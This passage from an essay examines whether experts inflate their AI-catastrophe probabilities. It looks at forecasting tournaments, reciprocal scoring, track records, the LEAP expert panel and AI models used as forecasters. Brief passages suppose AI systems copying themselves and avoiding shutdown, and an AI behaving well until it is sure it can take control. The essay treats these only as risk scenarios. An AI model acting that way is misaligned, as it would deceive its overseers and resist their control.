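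No direct evidence shows that AI researchers copy one another's figures. Nanda and Hubinger may both have said at least 10% because it is a round number that suits a serious but unlikely danger. AI Impacts' median of 5% also goes back to 2016, long before p(doom) became news. But AI Impacts' invitations link to earlier surveys, and newspapers have often repeated the 5% result. In September 2026 Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, and figures of 10%, 20% and more spread with it. Anyone who surveys AI researchers now could at least ask which estimates they had already heard.

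## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI catastrophe

Unlike surveys, forecasting tournaments grade people's probabilities once the outcomes are known, so exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who says 40% for each of a long series of 12% risks would have an average Brier penalty of about 0.18, compared with 0.11 for someone with the same information who says 12%.

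Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay the winners or to collect. A forecaster who cares only about her score can ignore the outcome in which everyone dies. In every other outcome, the Brier penalty is the square of her forecast, so her best score comes from saying 0%, even if she believes the risk is 90%. For a disaster that leaves survivors, the problem is the long wait for payment. At 3% interest, a $100 prize payable in 2100 is worth about $11 today, and few of today's forecasters will live to claim it.

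A bet on human extinction can pay the worried side first. A sceptic gives a worried friend $100 now, and the friend repays $200 in thirty years if humanity is still here. But this is also a loan at about 2.3% a year. Someone who thought extinction impossible would take the $100 if their savings earned 3%, so accepting the bet doesn't prove that a person is worried.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, tried to avoid these problems with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on particular dangers. Superforecasters are generalists whose past forecasts, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead, have proved among the most accurate.

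Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into teams that mixed the two, and finally looked at another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
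| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion hardly narrowed these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that participants could earn money by persuading others, yet few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

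The format may be partly to blame. Participants later complained about hasty notes, anonymous teammates and waiting more than a week for a reply. One remembered a teammate who believed that humanity could not end unless God decided it. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction more seriously than most people do.

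Some participants may have given figures lower than they believed. One, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw the published estimates of around 10% as the most alarmist view a sensible person could hold, and that they didn't want to look crazier than that. The briefing material listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The participant was only guessing at other people's motives, but such pressure would make the tournament's figures lower than what participants believed.

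The institute also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among different dangers. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1%. These forecasters, at least, would put money toward AI risk despite a low p(doom), contrary to what people assume when they inflate theirs to attract money for safety research.

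### Paying people to predict one another

The institute used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts that nobody can check in time. Each participant predicts what another group will forecast, and earns more the closer the prediction comes to that group's median. If the other group is working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer should be to do the same.

Suppose two teams of inspectors examine the engineer's dam, and each has to guess the other's median. Both find evidence for a risk of 12%. If each expects the other to rely on that evidence, both say 12% and earn full marks. But the local newspaper has been quoting 40%, the figure the engineer's colleague gave the council to frighten it. If each team expects the other to repeat that figure, both say 40% and again earn full marks, even though neither wants to frighten anyone. In that case, a team that kept to 12% would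 lose money.

The Bayesian truth serum is less vulnerable to this, because a famous figure that everyone repeats and everyone expects earns nothing extra.

The tournament asked participants for their own probabilities and, separately, for predictions of what others would say. Its bonuses for long-run questions depended on the predictions. This eased the pressure to copy others but left a participant's own p(doom) unchecked. Someone who believed 3% and wanted the published median to rise could have said 30% and still collected a bonus for correctly predicting that everyone else would say 3%.

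Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-run questions, so the lower estimates may reflect better judgment. But participants who already agreed with the superforecasters also had an advantage in guessing others' answers, because superforecasters made up nearly half of the participants, mostly gave very low estimates, and were much less likely to drop out.

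Paying tournament participants to persuade may also have made agreement harder. In the debating experiments, fifteen minutes of preparing a case was enough to shift people's beliefs towards it, and tournament participants spent months writing arguments meant to win over the other side.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, this time only on AI. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was initially 0.10% among eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 25% among eleven worried experts. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the worried experts. After eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%. Many participants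 did not attribute this limited movement to the arguments.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups also gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

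When the institute extended the deadline to a thousand years and included other disasters, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Despite their estimate of 0.12%, the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, and many of them regarded their own figures as worryingly high.

Did anyone in the worried group say 20% for effect? The project wasn't designed to find out, but one part of it would have made this awkward. Participants searched for cruxes, meaning questions that 2030 will settle and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group will find that AI has developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Suppose someone at 20% thinks this finding 40% likely and would respond by moving to 26%. To be consistent,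 they must move to 16% if the testers find nothing:

0.40 × 26% + 0.60 × 16% = 20%

These forecasters have said in advance how they will respond to good news, as Yardeni did when he promised to lower his odds of a Y2K recession if things improved. Someone who wants to keep others alarmed would rather not make that promise. In 2030, anyone can check which forecasters kept theirs.

The institute expects that resolving one of the best cruxes would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about 1.2 points. It has since looked for better cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters and gathered 75 candidate questions.

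The institute raises motivated reasoning as a possible reason why so much argument achieved so little. A commenter on its summary argues that the worried group has more to protect, because its members are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster could move from 0.1% to 2% or 3% and lose very little. That seems broadly fair, although some superforecasters may have been protecting their reputation for not falling for hype. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Relying on peers this way is sensible if they know something, but it can also keep a group from correcting a mistake.

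### Who has been right so far

Answers are now available for 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of them concerned progress in AI, and both groups underestimated that progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

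| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by nearly four to one. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to one, but that calculation assumes the questions were independent, when all four depended on how fast language models improved.

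On other subjects the experts had no such advantage. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends. The institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so identifying the tournament's best short-run forecasters does almost nothing to settle the argument about extinction.

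A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that several forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere rate the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. But the reader admitted to sharing their view and to basing the observation on only a few people.

Later forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In 2025, Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached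 94% by September 2026. Todd also reports one of the results released so far from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which the median researcher thought AI would not solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Company leaders had an obvious interest in predicting rapid progress, and rapid progress followed. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that they exaggerate to sell their products. The same interest could still affect what they say about danger, and nobody has a result to check those statements against.

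A better test of whether people exaggerate AI risk for effect would check whether those with a high p(doom) also exaggerate on questions that will be graded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

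As a group, the forecasters did not tend to exaggerate. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI reached 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They did overestimate the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when it was about 0.6%.

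This is mildly reassuring about worried people in general, but it is weak evidence about any particular p(doom). Someone who meant to exaggerate the risk of extinction would have good reason to be scrupulous about everything else, because an excellent record on benchmarks would make the one false figure more persuasive. Track records can expose people who exaggerate everywhere, but they can't expose someone who exaggerates only the estimates that nobody can check.

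Forecasters who are right about AI capabilities can still be wrong about the risk. A risk estimate combines how likely powerful AI is with how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it arrives, and benchmarks are evidence mainly about the first. When the 2022 tournament's superforecasters assumed that AI of roughly human-level ability would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. That large increase closed less than a third of the gap with the experts' 3%. In the smaller project, the two groups agreed almost exactly about the arrival of powerful AI, but one put the risk more than 150 times as high as the other.

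### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Regular questions with near deadlines should gradually show whose forecasts deserve trust. Results so far show that the panel can greatly underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd's 32% forecast for FrontierMath was part of this survey, and most other panelists' forecasts were even lower.

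LEAP's first report wrongly stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The survey had asked what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Critics on a forum pointed out in November 2025 that the report had treated this predicted share as a probability. An expert who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 30%, and so would an expert who thinks that outcome only slightly more likely than not.

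The probability an expert gives a scenario can differ greatly from the share of panellists they expect to choose it. An expert who sees a 2% chance of rapid progress may still expect a quarter of the panel to describe whatever happens as rapid. The institute's original wording made the 23% figure look like the probability of the scenario, which no expert had stated. Nobody seems to have intended to mislead, and the institute has since changed the wording. The report now gives 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the scenario.

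LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe directly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on that wave, gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The last column, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the experts' forecasts when they weren't asked to assume any scenario.

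| Deadline | If AI progress by 2030 is slow | If it is rapid | No scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

These columns allow the same kind of check that revealed the engineer's hidden forecast about the council. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the figures for 2030 and 2050 would imply about a 25% chance that it is rapid, and those for 2100 would imply about 38%. The panel also had a middle scenario, and medians from different questions need not fit together, so the mismatch isn't evidence of bad faith. But a person who gives all three numbers, rather than a single p(doom), has to keep them roughly consistent.

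The estimates are conditional on how fast AI improves, but not on how people respond. Some panellists wrote that early disasters would bring protective laws before a tenth of humanity died, and others disagreed. An expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid might think that AI is extremely dangerous but governments will respond well, or that AI is less dangerous but governments will respond badly. A campaigner can also quote the 10% without mentioning that it assumes rapid progress.

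Even a precise condition can exclude events people care about. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models were already public.

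### AI systems as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. Every week the models search the web and submit probabilities with short reasons. At launch there were four models, and their median forecast for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are more than twice the LEAP experts' figures. Harford reports AIRO's 2050 figure as less than 5%, perhaps because the forecasts had changed by the time he looked.

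AIRO's forecasts come from four AI models, two made by OpenAI and two by Anthropic. The models lack a person's financial and social motives for giving an estimate for effect, but decisions about training can influence what a model says about its own dangers. There is no sign that either company has steered these forecasts. The estimates still depend heavily on the choice of models. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

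The models are also trained on human writing, including things people said for effect. In Kauk's survey of 241 models, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive. Kauk suggests that capable models might assess AI's abilities more accurately, but admits that the results don't show this. AIRO's models can search the web before they answer, and their searches may well turn up Hubinger's 10% estimate.

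The general forecasting skill of AI models is no longer much in doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated around the same time that the best humans were still slightly ahead and would be for about six months. But ForecastBench uses questions that resolve fairly soon. Matching superforecasters is also weaker evidence of skill on this subject than on most, given superforecasters' record on AI.

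One advantage of AI forecasters over human experts is that researchers can run the audience test on them as often as they like. They can tell one copy of a model that legislators will read its answer, tell another that nobody will, and compare thousands of replies. Kauk used a single prompt for every model, so we can't tell from that study whether the figure depends on the audience.

### Harms small enough to observe

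AIRO and LEAP also ask about smaller disasters. AIRO's thresholds include events that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and Harford mentions losses as small as a thousand lives. He considers this an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, although superforecasters are known for doubting extinction. Both groups think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

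Asking about smaller harms limits exaggeration more than reciprocal scoring or AI forecasters do, because it connects an uncheckable estimate to ones that will be checked against events. Every catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also passes the 50-death threshold. The LEAP experts' estimates for 2050, 2% for the larger disaster and 62% for the smaller, therefore imply that about one in thirty futures with the smaller disaster also contains the larger one. If an advocate who privately agrees with them says 30% for the larger disaster and leaves the smaller at 62%, the two figures imply that AI kills about 800 million people in nearly half of the futures in which it kills at least 50. The advocate would have to defend that implication or make it look more reasonable by raising the smaller figure as well, which would then be tested as time passes.

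Observable conditions help in a similar way. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Anyone can give a model that test. If a model matched the team, an expert who had said 0.3% for effect would have to explain why their estimate didn't rise to 1.5%, or why it rose much further.

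When the threshold for catastrophe is low, people may report a modest disaster under an apocalyptic name. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years on current trends. If the 18 were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. The MIT survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, while LEAP's question required more than 800 million deaths, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the LEAP experts' estimate of 0.3% by 2030. A speaker could alarm an audience with accurate figures by leaving out the definition.

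Tracking observable harms also can't test every reason for fearing extinction. Someone may think that an AI system capable of taking control would behave well until it was sure of winning. That person can honestly give a high probability to catastrophe and a low one to earlier accidents, and ten years without accidents would not prove them wrong. But someone who had merely picked a frightening number could give the same explanation.
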